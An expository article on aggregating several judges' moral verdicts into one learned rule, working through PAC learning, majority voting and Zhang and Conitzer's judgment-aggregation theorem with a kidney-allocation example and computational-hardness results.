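# Learning one moral rule from many judges: when aggregation recovers the intended concept

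## Learning a moral rule from the verdicts of several judges

Learning a moral rule from other people's judgments is a problem in both learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can infer from examples, and social choice theory, the study of voting. Several people give yes-or-no answers about particular moral situations, and a program has to turn those answers into one general rule that also applies to situations none of them saw. The people disagree, so usually no rule matches all the answers. A programmer can fit one rule to all the answers, hold a vote on each situation, or hold a vote on each part of the rule, and these methods can lead to different rules. The question is when the resulting rule is the right one, assuming a right one exists.

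Kidney allocation is a concrete example. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 289 people online which of two patients should get a single kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and the matching software sometimes finds two equally large sets of transplants. It isn't practical to survey people each time this happens, so the software must have a policy in advance.

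### Cases, features and rules

A case is a situation to judge, here a pair of patients, one on the left and one on the right. Features are the yes-or-no facts that describe it. Conitzer, in *Social Choice for Moral AI*, a set of lecture slides, takes as a feature whether the patient on the left is younger, and as the answer to predict whether that patient should have priority. The three attributes above then give three features:

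- x1: the patient on the left is the younger one
- x2: the patient on the left drank less
- x3: the patient on the left is in better general health

In the case (1, 0, 1), for example, the patient on the left is younger and healthier but did not drink less. A judge is anyone, expert or lay, whose answers the program receives, and a verdict is a judge's yes or no on one case.

A rule, which learning theory calls a concept, is a function from cases to verdicts. Three features make eight possible cases, and a rule may give yes or no on each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Most of these are arbitrary patterns of verdicts that nobody would defend, so a programmer fixes a rule class C, the set of rules that the learner may give as its answer. One of the simplest classes consists of conjunctions. A conjunction has a fixed list of features and gives a yes exactly when all of them are present. For example,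 "x1 and x3" gives priority to the patient on the left if that patient is both younger and healthier, regardless of what either patient drank. Over three features there are eight conjunctions, one for each possible list, including the empty list, which gives a yes in every case.

Conjunctions are a crude way to allocate kidneys. If one patient is younger and the other is healthier, "x1 and x3" outputs no whichever patient is on the left, so something else has to break the tie. Conjunctions also can't weigh a large advantage against a small one. But they let a reader follow every step of the learning by hand.

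### Learning from one judge who makes no errors

Suppose first that a single judge's verdicts always agree with the correct rule, c\*. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) founded probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the theory that now describes this situation. The learner sees cases drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution, along with the judge's verdict on each, and then outputs a rule h from the class.

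To score h, take a fresh random case from the same distribution and ask how likely it is that h and c\* give different verdicts on it. This probability is the disagreement distance d(h, c\*). The learner has two tolerances, an error ε and a failure probability δ, and it succeeds if

d(h, c\*) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* why both tolerances are necessary. ε allows for errors on cases so rare that they may never appear in the sample, since the learner cannot be expected to get these right. δ allows for the chance that the sample as a whole is unrepresentative. For example, if nearly all the pairs happened to consist of two patients of the same age, the verdicts would show almost nothing about the weight of age. The guarantee holds only for cases from the same source as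 the sample. If a rule is learned from the pairs in an online survey, the guarantee does not cover the pairs in a hospital with a different mix of patients.

For conjunctions there is a learning method simple enough to run on paper, the elimination algorithm. The learner starts with every condition on the list. Each time the judge accepts a case, the learner strikes out every condition that the case lacks. Rejected cases change nothing. Here is a run with a judge whose rule is x1 alone, priority to the younger patient:

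| Case (x1, x2, x3) | Verdict | Conditions left on the list |
|---|---|---|
| before the first case | | x1, x2, x3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | yes | x1, x3 |
| (0, 1, 1) | no | x1, x3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | yes | x1 |

The learner can safely strike any feature that an accepted case lacks, because an accepted case has every feature that the judge's rule requires. The learner's list therefore always contains the judge's whole list, perhaps with some extra conditions, so its only possible error is to refuse a case that the judge would accept. The learner can ignore rejected cases because a list at least as strict as the judge's already refuses them. An extra condition such as x3 stays on the list only as long as every accepted case has that feature. If accepted cases without x3 are common, the learner will soon see one and strike the condition. If they are very rare, the condition may remain, but it will seldom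 cause a wrong verdict.

How many cases are enough? Call a rule bad if its disagreement distance from c\* is more than ε. A bad rule matches the judge on one random case with probability below 1 − ε, and on m independent cases with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |C| bad rules, where |C| is the number of rules in the class, so the chance that even one of them matches the whole sample is below |C|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

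m = (ln|C| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many cases, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that any rule in the class that agrees with all the verdicts is within ε of the correct one. The elimination algorithm always ends with a rule that agrees with all the verdicts. Learning theorists usually drop the constants and say the bound is of order log(|C|/δ)/ε.

The number of cases the learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules in the class. Ten features give 1,024 conjunctions, and for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the learner needs 100 cases. Twenty features give more than a million conjunctions, but the learner needs only 169 cases. The class still has to be small compared with the set of all rules. If the learner allowed all 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules over ten features, the formula would give over 7,000 random cases, although only 1,024 different cases exist. Such a learner has more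 or less memorised the judge's verdicts. The reduction in cases comes entirely from restricting the class, which helps only if the class contains the correct rule.

Zhang and Conitzer (2019), in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments*, require recovery rather than a good approximation: the learner must output c\* itself with probability at least 1 − δ. If any two different rules in a finite class are at least a distance α apart, the only rule within α/2 of c\* is c\* itself, so recovery amounts to approximation with ε = α/2. But α can be very small. Suppose that all 1,024 cases over ten features are equally likely. The conjunction of all ten conditions and a conjunction of nine of them differ on exactly one case, so α is 1/1,024, and the formula gives about 20,000 cases, compared with 100 for 90% accuracy.

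### Several judges, each with a rule of their own

A second judge adds nothing if the first makes no errors. But people asked about kidneys make errors, or at least contradict each other, and Zhang and Conitzer extend the PAC model to cover this. There is still one correct rule, c\*, and each judge has their own random variation on it, independent of the other judges' variations. Each judge gets a batch of random cases and applies their own rule to them without error. The learner knows which judge gave each verdict and has to recover c\*.

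A judge here errs by consistently applying a wrong rule, so asking the same judge again does not help. It would help in the more familiar models of noisy data, where every answer has some chance of being wrong. Suppose the correct rule is x1 and one judge also requires x3. If the eight cases are equally likely, this judge is always wrong on the two cases where x1 is present and x3 absent, a quarter of the total. A thousand more verdicts from this judge would teach the learner the wrong rule more precisely. Only judges who err on other cases can expose the mistake. Zhang and Conitzer therefore begin by asking how many people to recruit and how many cases to put to each.

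The model assumes that there is a correct moral rule to distort. Zhang and Conitzer do not argue that such a rule exists, and they allow sceptical readers to treat it as a "useful fiction", as voting theorists sometimes do.

### What a majority can do for a single question

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the Condorcet jury theorem, which gives conditions under which many fallible judges are more reliable than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem in modern form for a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every judge has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half. The judges are also independent, meaning that whether one of them is right has no bearing on whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of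 judges (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

The majority's accuracy can rise quickly with the number of judges. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that if each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, the majority of 51 about 93%, and the majority of 101 about 98%. With 101 judges, the share of right answers averages 60% and typically varies by about five percentage points either way by chance. The majority is wrong only when the share falls below 50%, a drop of more than twice that typical variation, which happens about one time in fifty.

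The majority's reliability depends heavily on p. Judges who are right 51% of the time have a margin of one point against the same five points of scatter, and 101 of them produce a correct majority only 58% of the time. According to *Long descriptions for some figures in Jury Theorems*, a supplement to the encyclopedia entry, a majority needs 17 judges to pass 80% reliability if p is 60%, and 1,771 if p is 51%. If p is below one half, a majority is less reliable than a single judge. For example, 101 independent judges who are each right 40% of the time give a correct majority about 2% of the time. Independence is also hard to achieve. Judges who vote in secret and have never spoken to each other can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence or the same concepts.

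If a hospital had to decide about only one pair of patients, and had about a hundred judges who met the theorem's conditions, it could take a majority vote and be fairly confident in the result. But a rule has to give verdicts on all the pairs, and the theorem alone doesn't cover that.

One problem is that a judge who is right on 60% of cases overall may not have a 60% chance of being right on each case. Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, analyzed 127 multiple-choice tests given to undergraduates. The average student score was about 62%. An imaginary student who gave the most popular answer to every question would have scored about 87% on average and beaten the class mean on every test. This strongly supports the idea behind the theorem. But some questions had a wrong option that drew a disproportionate share of the class, and when Miller reused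 those questions in later semesters, the answers clustered in the same way. Where the wrong option was the most popular, a larger class would only have made the wrong result more certain, and the same would be true of adding judges to a moral case with a tempting wrong answer.

Even if every judge did have a 60% chance of being right on every case, majorities that are each right 98% of the time would still be wrong on about twenty of the 1,024 cases that ten features produce. That is a good approximation by the PAC standard, but it does not recover the intended rule exactly.

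The learner also can't simply count the votes on each case, because each judge in Zhang and Conitzer's model sees only a random batch of cases, and many cases get few votes or none. It has to infer how the absent judges would have voted, which again depends on a rule class.

Finally, a rule's verdicts on some cases constrain its verdicts on others. If a conjunction accepts (1, 1, 0), x3 is not on its list, and if it also accepts (1, 0, 1), neither is x2. At most x1 remains, so the conjunction must accept (1, 0, 0) as well. Separate majority votes on the three cases do not enforce this constraint. The judges could instead vote on whether each condition, such as x2, belongs on the list, and the verdicts could be derived from the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same choice for groups that must judge several linked propositions, where members can vote directly on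 a conclusion or vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. Which procedure is more likely to reach the truth about the conclusion depends, roughly, on whether the members are better judges of the conclusion or of the premises.

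## Rules that fit every judge but not the group

Zhang and Conitzer introduce their model with an invented example in which three judges, Alice, Bob and Charlie, give three verdicts each. With the kidney features, the verdicts look like this, where a yes gives priority to the patient on the left:

| Judge | x1 (younger) | x2 (drank less) | x3 (healthier) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
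| Alice | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Charlie | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Charlie | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Charlie | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

Each judge alone is easy to fit with a conjunction. Alice's yes verdicts rule out x2 and x3 as conditions, leaving x1. Bob's only yes rules out x2, leaving "x1 and x3". His rule needs both conditions because he rejected (1, 0, 0), which x1 alone would accept, and (0, 0, 1), which x3 alone would accept. Charlie's only yes rules out x3, leaving "x1 and x2", although x2 alone would fit his verdicts equally well.

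No rule of any kind fits all nine verdicts, since Alice accepts (1, 0, 0) and the other two reject it. The learner has to go against somebody, and Zhang and Conitzer compare two ways of choosing whom. One is the pooled fit, the conjunction that conflicts with the fewest verdicts. The other gives each of the four distinct cases its majority verdict, then looks for the conjunction that conflicts with the fewest of those four labels. The majority says no to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and yes to (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The eight possible conjunctions score as follows:

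| Conjunction | Conflicts with the nine verdicts | Conflicts with the four majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| always yes | 4 | 2 |
| x1 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 3 | 1 |
| x3 | 5 | 2 |
| x1 and x2 | 3 | 1 |
| x1 and x3 | 3 | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | 5 | 2 |
| x1, x2 and x3 | 5 | 2 |

The pooled fit is x1, which contradicts Bob's and Charlie's labels on (1, 0, 0) and matches all the others. Four conjunctions fit the majority labels equally well, but they are quite different policies. One favours the younger patient regardless of how much either patient drank, and another favours the lighter drinker regardless of age.

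The two methods differ because the pooled fit depends on the size of each majority, while the majority labels treat all four cases alike. On (1, 0, 0) the vote was two to one, so any rule conflicts with at least one verdict, and going against the majority adds one more conflict. On each of the other three cases the vote was two to nothing, so going against the majority adds two conflicts.

Some of those margins depend on which cases each judge happened to see, not just on the pooled fit using more of the evidence. Charlie never saw (1, 0, 1), which both of the conjunctions that fit Charlie's verdicts reject. Bob never saw (1, 1, 0), which his conjunction also rejects. Suppose all three had judged all eight cases, using x1, "x1 and x3" and "x1 and x2". Then x1 would have no advantage, because each of those three conjunctions would conflict with four of the 24 verdicts.

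### Why no conjunction fits the majority

A conjunction that accepts (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) must also accept (1, 0, 0). The majority accepts the first two cases and rejects the third, so no conjunction matches the majority. This is true even if conjunctions can require a feature to be absent, because the two accepted cases differ on x2 and x3, so a conjunction that accepts both can't include a condition on either feature.

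The constraint extends to any number of features. Call the overlap of two cases the case that has only the features they share. A conjunction accepts the overlap exactly when it accepts both cases. As Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, point out, the only rules with this property are conjunctions and the two constant rules, always yes and always no. To see why, take a rule with the property that accepts something, and form the overlap of all the cases it accepts. The rule must accept that overlap, and every case with at least the same features. The features of the overlap are therefore the rule's list of conditions. (Filmus and colleagues study the property because panels of legal judges who vote on linked questions run into it too.)

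A learner that worked out each judge's whole rule before taking the vote would have the same trouble:

| Case | Alice: x1 | Bob: x1 and x3 | Charlie: x1 and x2 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | yes | no | no | no |
| (1, 0, 1) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| (1, 1, 0) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| (1, 1, 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| the four cases without x1 | no | no | no | no |

The majority's rule is "x1 and (x2 or x3)", which gives the patient on the left priority if that patient is younger and has at least one of the other two advantages. So the majority of three conjunctions is not always a conjunction. The result is the same if Charlie's rule is x2 alone, because he then also accepts two cases without x1, but Alice and Bob outvote him on both.

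It is a weighted threshold rule, in which each feature earns points and the answer is yes if the total reaches a threshold. Here being younger earns two points, each of the other features earns one, and the threshold is three. A programmer could widen the rule class to include such rules and accept this one unchanged. It conflicts with only three of the 24 verdicts in the complete table, fewer than any conjunction does. But if the correct rule is a conjunction, this one must be wrong.

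The error in this example would be small, since the majority's rule differs from x1, for instance, on only one case in eight. With more judges, the error can be very large. Suppose there are 101 features and 101 judges, each of whom judges by a different single feature. The majority says yes when at least 51 features are present. If all combinations of features are equally likely, even the closest conjunction gives a different verdict about 46% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

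### What a perfect fit shows

The three perfect fits are only weak evidence that these judges really think in conjunctions. If Alice had decided each of her verdicts by coin toss, some conjunction would have fitted them all half the time. For Bob and for Charlie, the chance is five in eight. If all three had tossed coins, each judge's verdicts would have fitted some conjunction perfectly about one time in five.

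The verdicts don't always fit only one conjunction, either. Alice's also fit "always yes", because the patient on the left was the younger one in all three of her cases. Her verdict on (0, 0, 1) would show which rule she follows. This ambiguity can also affect the group's rule. If Alice's rule is really "always yes" and Charlie's is x2, the majority of the three becomes "x2 or (x1 and x3)", which, unlike "x1 and (x2 or x3)", gives priority to an older patient who drank less.

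More cases would help. For eight conjunctions, the PAC bound requires 51 random cases per judge to reach 90% accuracy with 95% confidence. If a conjunction fits that many of Alice's verdicts, it very probably predicts most of her others, even if she reaches her verdicts in some other way.

### The correct rule and its distorted copies

Whether the pooled fit or a majority is better depends on what the right answer is and how judges come to depart from it. Zhang and Conitzer's definition of PAC judgment aggregation specifies both. For each rule that might be correct, a noisy mapping ν gives the probability that a judge holds each distorted copy of it. Each of m judges gets a rule at random from ν(c\*), where c\* is the correct rule, and uses it to answer ℓ random cases. The goal is recovery, and the better method achieves it with fewer judges or fewer verdicts. In the example, m and ℓ are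 both three.

The cases are random, so nobody can send Alice the one case that would identify her rule. Zhang and Conitzer also discuss letting the learner choose the cases, which can reduce the number of questions needed. They warn that the best cases to ask about depend on the rule class, so a researcher who later tries a different class could not simply reuse the data.

The definition doesn't specify which ν is realistic, and the answer can depend entirely on ν. If judges never forget a condition of the correct rule but add each condition the rule lacks with probability 1/4, then the nine verdicts are possible only if the correct rule is x1 or "always yes". They are four times as likely under x1, so the pooled fit is a good guess.

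Now suppose that judges never add a condition but sometimes forget one. The correct list must then contain x1 and x3, because Bob's does, and x2, because Charlie's does. The only possible correct rule is "x1, x2 and x3", which conflicts with five of the nine verdicts, and no conjunction conflicts with more. Here the pooled fit is certainly wrong. With enough judges it would be correct, provided each judge forgets any given condition less than half the time, independently of the other conditions. But the nine verdicts don't show whether these judges are adding conditions or forgetting them.

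### Distorted rules and random flips

The usual theory of noisy data makes a much friendlier assumption. In the model of Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, every verdict starts out correct and then flips with some probability η, below one half, independently of all the others. Take a rule at disagreement distance d from the correct one. It conflicts with a verdict either because the rule is wrong and the verdict is right, or because the rule is right and the verdict is wrong, so its expected rate of conflict is

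d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The expected rate of conflict is always lowest when d is zero, which is the case for the correct rule. With enough verdicts, the pooled fit therefore finds the correct rule, even if 40% of the verdicts are wrong.

There is no such assurance when judges apply distorted rules, even if they are much more accurate. For example, if the correct rule is "x1, x2 and x3", all eight cases are equally likely, and 60% of judges leave out x3 but are otherwise perfect, those judges err only on (1, 1, 0), so just 7.5% of all verdicts are wrong. But the correct rule conflicts with those 7.5%, while "x1 and x2" conflicts with only 5%. Adding judges and cases makes the pooled fit more likely to pick the wrong rule. If the same 7.5% of errors were random flips, "x1 and x2" would conflict with about 18% of verdicts, and the correct rule would fit much better. Random flips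 spread the errors over all the cases, whereas a common distortion concentrates them on the same cases, where they can outnumber the correct verdicts.

In another respect, distorted rules are easier to deal with than random flips. The verdicts of a judge who applies a distorted rule always fit some rule in the class, so with enough cases the learner can identify that rule exactly. With random flips, Angluin and Laird note, even one wrong verdict may leave no rule that matches all the data. A judge who randomly flips 10% of verdicts has about a 0.5% chance of getting through 51 cases without a flip. With three cases the chance is 73%, which is another reason not to read much into the perfect fits in the example.

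Asking a judge the same question twice doesn't always show whether the judge errs at random or follows a distorted rule. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) models workers whose errors are random from case to case but permanent, so a worker who sees the same case again gives the same answer. Such a worker follows no simple rule despite being consistent, so only a pattern across different cases reveals a distorted rule.

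Real people seem to show both stable differences and passing lapses. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates the two statistically, using 500 pairs of sentences for which four people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Two months later, the same people reviewed everyone's answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. Departures from the consensus answer varied most from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), and less between people (0.30) and between the two rounds (0.22). These are judgments about language, and four people are too few to measure personal differences precisely, but the variation between rounds gives reason to doubt Zhang and Conitzer's assumption that judges never slip in applying their own rules. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement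 among annotators, treats systematic variation, but not random variation, as structure that a model can learn, so the distinction also matters for what a learner can achieve.

### Why it helps to know who gave each verdict

Without the names, the nine verdicts are only a count of yeses and noes on four cases. The learner could not tell whether one person said yes to both (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and would then have to accept (1, 0, 0), or whether two people with different rules each said yes to one of them. The learner's problem would be closer to the one Blum and Chalasani (1992) study in *Learning Switching Concepts*, where the rule behind the labels can switch from one example to the next.

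When each verdict comes with the judge's name, the learner can infer some verdicts that nobody gave. Three judges and eight cases make 24 possible verdicts, of which 15 are missing. If the judges use conjunctions, the learner can infer nine of the 15. Bob's three answers determine his other five, Charlie's answers determine three more of his, and Alice's determine one more of hers, since every conjunction that fits her answers accepts (1, 1, 1). Adding Charlie's inferred no also corrects the tally for (1, 0, 1), which then has a two-to-one majority. The names would not have helped if each judge had given only one verdict.

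Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, prove that knowing which source each example came from can determine whether learning succeeds in a harsher setting. An adversary controls fewer than half of the data sources and can replace their data with anything. The other sources all draw their data from the same distribution. A learner that knows the source of each example can keep only the sources that resemble at least half of the others. As the amount of data per source grows, its error approaches the lowest that any rule in the class can achieve, for a broad range of rule classes that includes every finite one. A learner that merges all the data first has no such guarantee. If the adversary controls a fifth of the sources, then in some situations the merged learner's error exceeds 3% with a probability of more than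 one in twenty, however much data it has.

That filter relies on a majority of sources being honest. In Zhang and Conitzer's model every judge may be somewhat wrong, as at least two of Alice, Bob and Charlie must be, so discarding the outliers and trusting the rest is not enough. The pooled fit doesn't use the judges' names, and whether it recovers c\* depends entirely on how the distorted copies are spread around c\*.

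## Fitting one rule to all the verdicts at once

The learner picks the rule that conflicts with the fewest of the pooled verdicts, which learning theorists call empirical error minimisation. Zhang and Conitzer use two numbers, a gap α and a spread β, to describe how the distorted copies lie around the correct rule. They prove a theorem that uses α, β and the size of the class of rules to calculate how many judges and verdicts are enough to recover the correct rule.

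### The gap, the spread and the size of the class

Write c_ν for the rule of a randomly drawn judge when the correct rule is c. The theorem has two conditions:

- For every rule c in the class and every other rule c′, E[d(c, c_ν)] ≤ E[d(c′, c_ν)] − α, where α is positive.
- For every c and c′, the distance d(c′, c_ν) is sub-Gaussian with parameter β.

If both hold, the pooled fit is the correct rule with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as the number of judges m is at least of order log(|C|/δ)·β²/α² and the total number of verdicts ℓm is at least of order log(|C|/δ)/α².

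The first condition means that a distorted copy is on average closer to its original than to any other rule, by at least α. In the earlier example, the correct rule is "x1, x2 and x3", all eight cases are equally likely, and some judges leave out x3. If 40% of judges leave it out, a random judge's rule is on average 0.05 from the correct rule and 0.075 from "x1 and x2", the next closest rule, so the gap is 0.025. If 60% leave it out, the two distances swap and the condition fails. The theorem requires a gap at every rule because the learner doesn't know which one is correct, but the proof uses only the gap at c\*.

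If judges make no errors, the gap equals the distance between the two closest rules in the class, and errors can only shrink it. Zhang and Conitzer calculate the gap for rules that give each of n features a weight of +1 or −1, with all cases equally likely and judges who replace each weight by a coin toss with probability η. The gap is then of order (1 − η)/√n. The logarithm of the number of rules grows in proportion to n, so the number of verdicts in the theorem grows like n².

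The spread β limits how much the judges differ from one another. For any given rule, the distance to a judge's rule varies from judge to judge. If this distance is sub-Gaussian with parameter β, the chance that it exceeds its average by t or more is at most e^(−t²/(2β²)), as it is for a normal distribution with standard deviation β. Distances lie between 0 and 1, so β = 1/2 always works. If every judge's rule is within γ of the correct one, β is at most γ, so β is zero when judges make no errors.

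The term log|C| appears for the same reason as in ordinary PAC learning, since the sample must be large enough not to be misleading about any rule in the class. But the theorem has α² where the PAC bound has ε. With an error-free judge, a single conflict eliminates a rule. Here every rule, including the correct one, may conflict with some verdicts, so the learner has to compare rates of conflict. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many verdicts.

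### The proof in two steps

Each rule has three rates of conflict. The sample rate is the share of the collected verdicts that the rule contradicts. The panel rate is the share it would contradict if the same judges judged an unlimited number of random cases. This equals the rule's average distance from the judges' own rules. The population rate is the rule's expected distance from the rule of a randomly drawn judge. The pooled fit has the lowest sample rate, but the gap condition is about the population rate, so the proof has to show that the sample and population rates are close for every rule.

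The first step shows that the sampled verdicts represent these judges. Once the judges are fixed, their verdicts are independent, because the cases are. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For any one rule, the chance that the sample rate and the panel rate differ by more than α/6 is at most

2e^(−ℓmα²/18).

Only the total number of verdicts matters here, however they are divided among the judges.

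The second step shows that these judges represent the population. The panel rate is an average of m independent distances, each with spread β, so the average has spread β/√m. The chance that it differs from the population rate by more than α/6 is at most

2e^(−mα²/(72β²)).

The number of verdicts per judge has dropped out, so asking the same judges more questions does not reduce this chance.

With enough judges and verdicts, each of these chances is at most δ/(2|C|). There are two for each of the |C| rules, so the chance that anything goes wrong is at most δ. If nothing does, every sample rate is within α/3 of its population rate. Suppose α is 0.1 and the correct rule has a population rate of 20%, so every other rule has at least 30%. In the sample, the correct rule then conflicts with at most 23.3% of the verdicts and every other rule with at least 26.7%, so the pooled fit is the correct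 rule.

### More judges or more verdicts from each

Solving the two bounds for the number of verdicts and the number of judges gives

ℓm ≥ 18·ln(4|C|/δ)/α² and m ≥ 72β²·ln(4|C|/δ)/α².

For 1,024 possible conjunctions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 11.3, and about 20,400 verdicts suffice. If β is 0.1, they can come from about 815 judges who give 25 verdicts each, 2,037 judges who give ten each, or 20,365 judges who give one each. But 400 judges would be too few to satisfy the second bound, no matter how many verdicts each gave.

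Dividing the first bound by the second gives 1/(4β²), the number of verdicts per judge beyond which extra verdicts can't reduce the number of judges needed. This limit is 25 when β = 0.1 and 1 when β = 1/2. So the more alike the judges are, the further a programmer can reduce the number of judges by asking each one more questions.

With enough judges, one verdict from each is always sufficient. The chance that a random judge's verdict on a random case contradicts a rule equals that rule's population rate, so these verdicts sample the population directly, and the learner doesn't need to know any single judge's rule.

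A shorter proof gives a much smaller bound for this case. Applying Hoeffding's inequality once, with a tolerance of α/2, shows that 2·ln(2|C|/δ)/α² judges suffice, or about 2,100 in the example. The figure of 20,400 is therefore safe, and the true requirement may be far lower. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a bound of the same form for verdicts that flip at random, with α replaced by ε(1 − 2η), the gap between the correct rule and a rule at distance ε when verdicts flip at rate η.

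However, a gap of 0.1 is large for a set of 1,024 conjunctions. If they are built from ten features and all cases are equally likely, the gap can't exceed 1/1,024, the fraction of cases on which the two closest conjunctions disagree. With a gap that small, the theorem's constants give a sample size of more than 200 million verdicts.

Choosing better cases greatly reduces the number of verdicts needed. Suppose the judges see only the ten cases that lack exactly one feature, each equally often. A conjunction rejects such a case exactly when it requires the missing feature, so any two conjunctions differ on at least one of the ten cases. If judges get each condition wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the gap is 0.08, and the constants give about 31,800 verdicts. Even this number is very cautious, since if seven such judges each judged all ten cases, the pooled fit would be the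 correct rule about 97% of the time.

### What the pooled fit converges to

Most of the proof works without the gap condition. If α is just a tolerance that the programmer picks, the same numbers of judges and verdicts ensure that the population rate of the pooled fit is within 2α/3 of the lowest in the class. With more data, the method therefore converges to the best-fitting rule for the population, the one with the smallest expected distance from a randomly drawn judge. (If several rules tie, it may end up with any of them.) The gap condition ensures that this rule is the correct one.

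That is an assumption about how people err. The verdicts can't confirm it because they don't show whether judges have added conditions or forgotten them. Zhang and Conitzer mention an extreme case in which every rule has only one distorted copy, which is a different rule. All the judges then agree, and the pooled fit is certain to be wrong.

The assumption can also hold when every judge is wrong. Suppose the correct rule is "x1, x2 and x3" and each judge forgets exactly one of the three conditions, chosen at random. If all cases are equally likely, the correct rule differs from every judge's rule on 1/8 of cases, while a rule such as "x1 and x2" differs from the judges' rules on an average of 1/6 of cases. With enough data, the pooled fit is therefore the correct rule, which is stricter than any judge's own.

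This outcome is guaranteed if more than half of the judges are right on every case, because any other rule then contradicts more judges than it agrees with wherever it departs from the correct one. But the condition isn't necessary. Suppose x1 is correct and equal numbers of judges use Alice's rule, x1, Bob's rule, "x1 and x3", and Charlie's rule, "x1 and x2". Two thirds of the judges then wrongly reject (1, 0, 0). The best-fitting conjunction is still x1 if (1, 0, 0) is rarer than both (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). If (1, 1, 0) is the rarest of the three, the best-fitting conjunction is "x1 and x3". A hospital could therefore get a different policy from the same judges by changing the mix of patients in its survey.

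Learning theorists call this method agnostic learning when they assume nothing about the errors. *Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane* (Eden, Glinskih and Raskhodnikova, 2025) traces the framework to Haussler and to Kearns, Schapire and Sellie. The learner receives cases with yes-or-no labels from an arbitrary source. It must, with high probability, output a rule with an error of at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves on labels from that source. Random judges who each give a verdict on one random case are such a source, and OPT is the population rate of the best-fitting rule. In the earlier example, if 60% of judges leave out x3, OPT is 5%. The guarantee concerns how well the rule matches the verdicts, so it holds whether or not there is a correct rule.

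### Finding the rule with the fewest conflicts

Eden and colleagues note that theorists understand the data requirements of agnostic learning much better than its running time. Zhang and Conitzer's theorem doesn't guarantee that the computation will be fast. With ten features, a computer can score all 1,024 conjunctions, but each additional feature doubles their number. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this growth with a salad bar. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would take 13 days to find the best salad from 50 ingredients, and about 37 years from 60.

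Finding the conjunction with the fewest conflicts is NP-hard in general. If a computer could always do it in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size, it could also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

Angluin and Laird proved the hardness by way of a puzzle called vertex cover. Given a street map, choose as few junctions as possible so that every street has a chosen junction at one end or the other. Diochnos sets out how to turn the map into verdicts:

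- Each junction becomes a feature.
- For each junction, there is one yes, on the case that lacks only that junction's feature.
- For each street, there are identical noes on the case that lacks only the features of its two ends. The number of copies is one more than the number of junctions.

Each condition in a conjunction now adds one conflict, because it rejects the one accepted case that lacks the feature. Accepting a street's case creates more conflicts than including every junction would, so the best conjunction must include at least one end of every street. Its conditions are therefore a smallest set of junctions that does this. Judges who all use conjunctions could produce these verdicts if each judge gave only one of them, since any single verdict fits some conjunction.

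Finding a conjunction that comes close to the best one is also hard. Feldman (2006) proved in *Optimal Hardness Results for Maximizing Agreements with Monomials* that for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to come within a factor of 2 − ε of the highest possible agreement with the data. A monomial is a conjunction, which in this literature may also require a feature to be absent. A factor of 2 is trivial, because either "always yes" or "always no" matches at least half of the verdicts. Earlier results had only ruled out coming within about 2% of the best agreement.

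Letting the learner answer with any weighted threshold rule does not help either, although this much larger class contains every conjunction. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved that, for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a threshold rule that matches a fraction 1/2 + ε of the verdicts, even when some conjunction matches a fraction 1 − ε of them. For example, when a conjunction matches 99% of the verdicts, finding a threshold rule that matches 51% is still NP-hard. Many standard learning methods, including the perceptron and support vector machines, output threshold rules.

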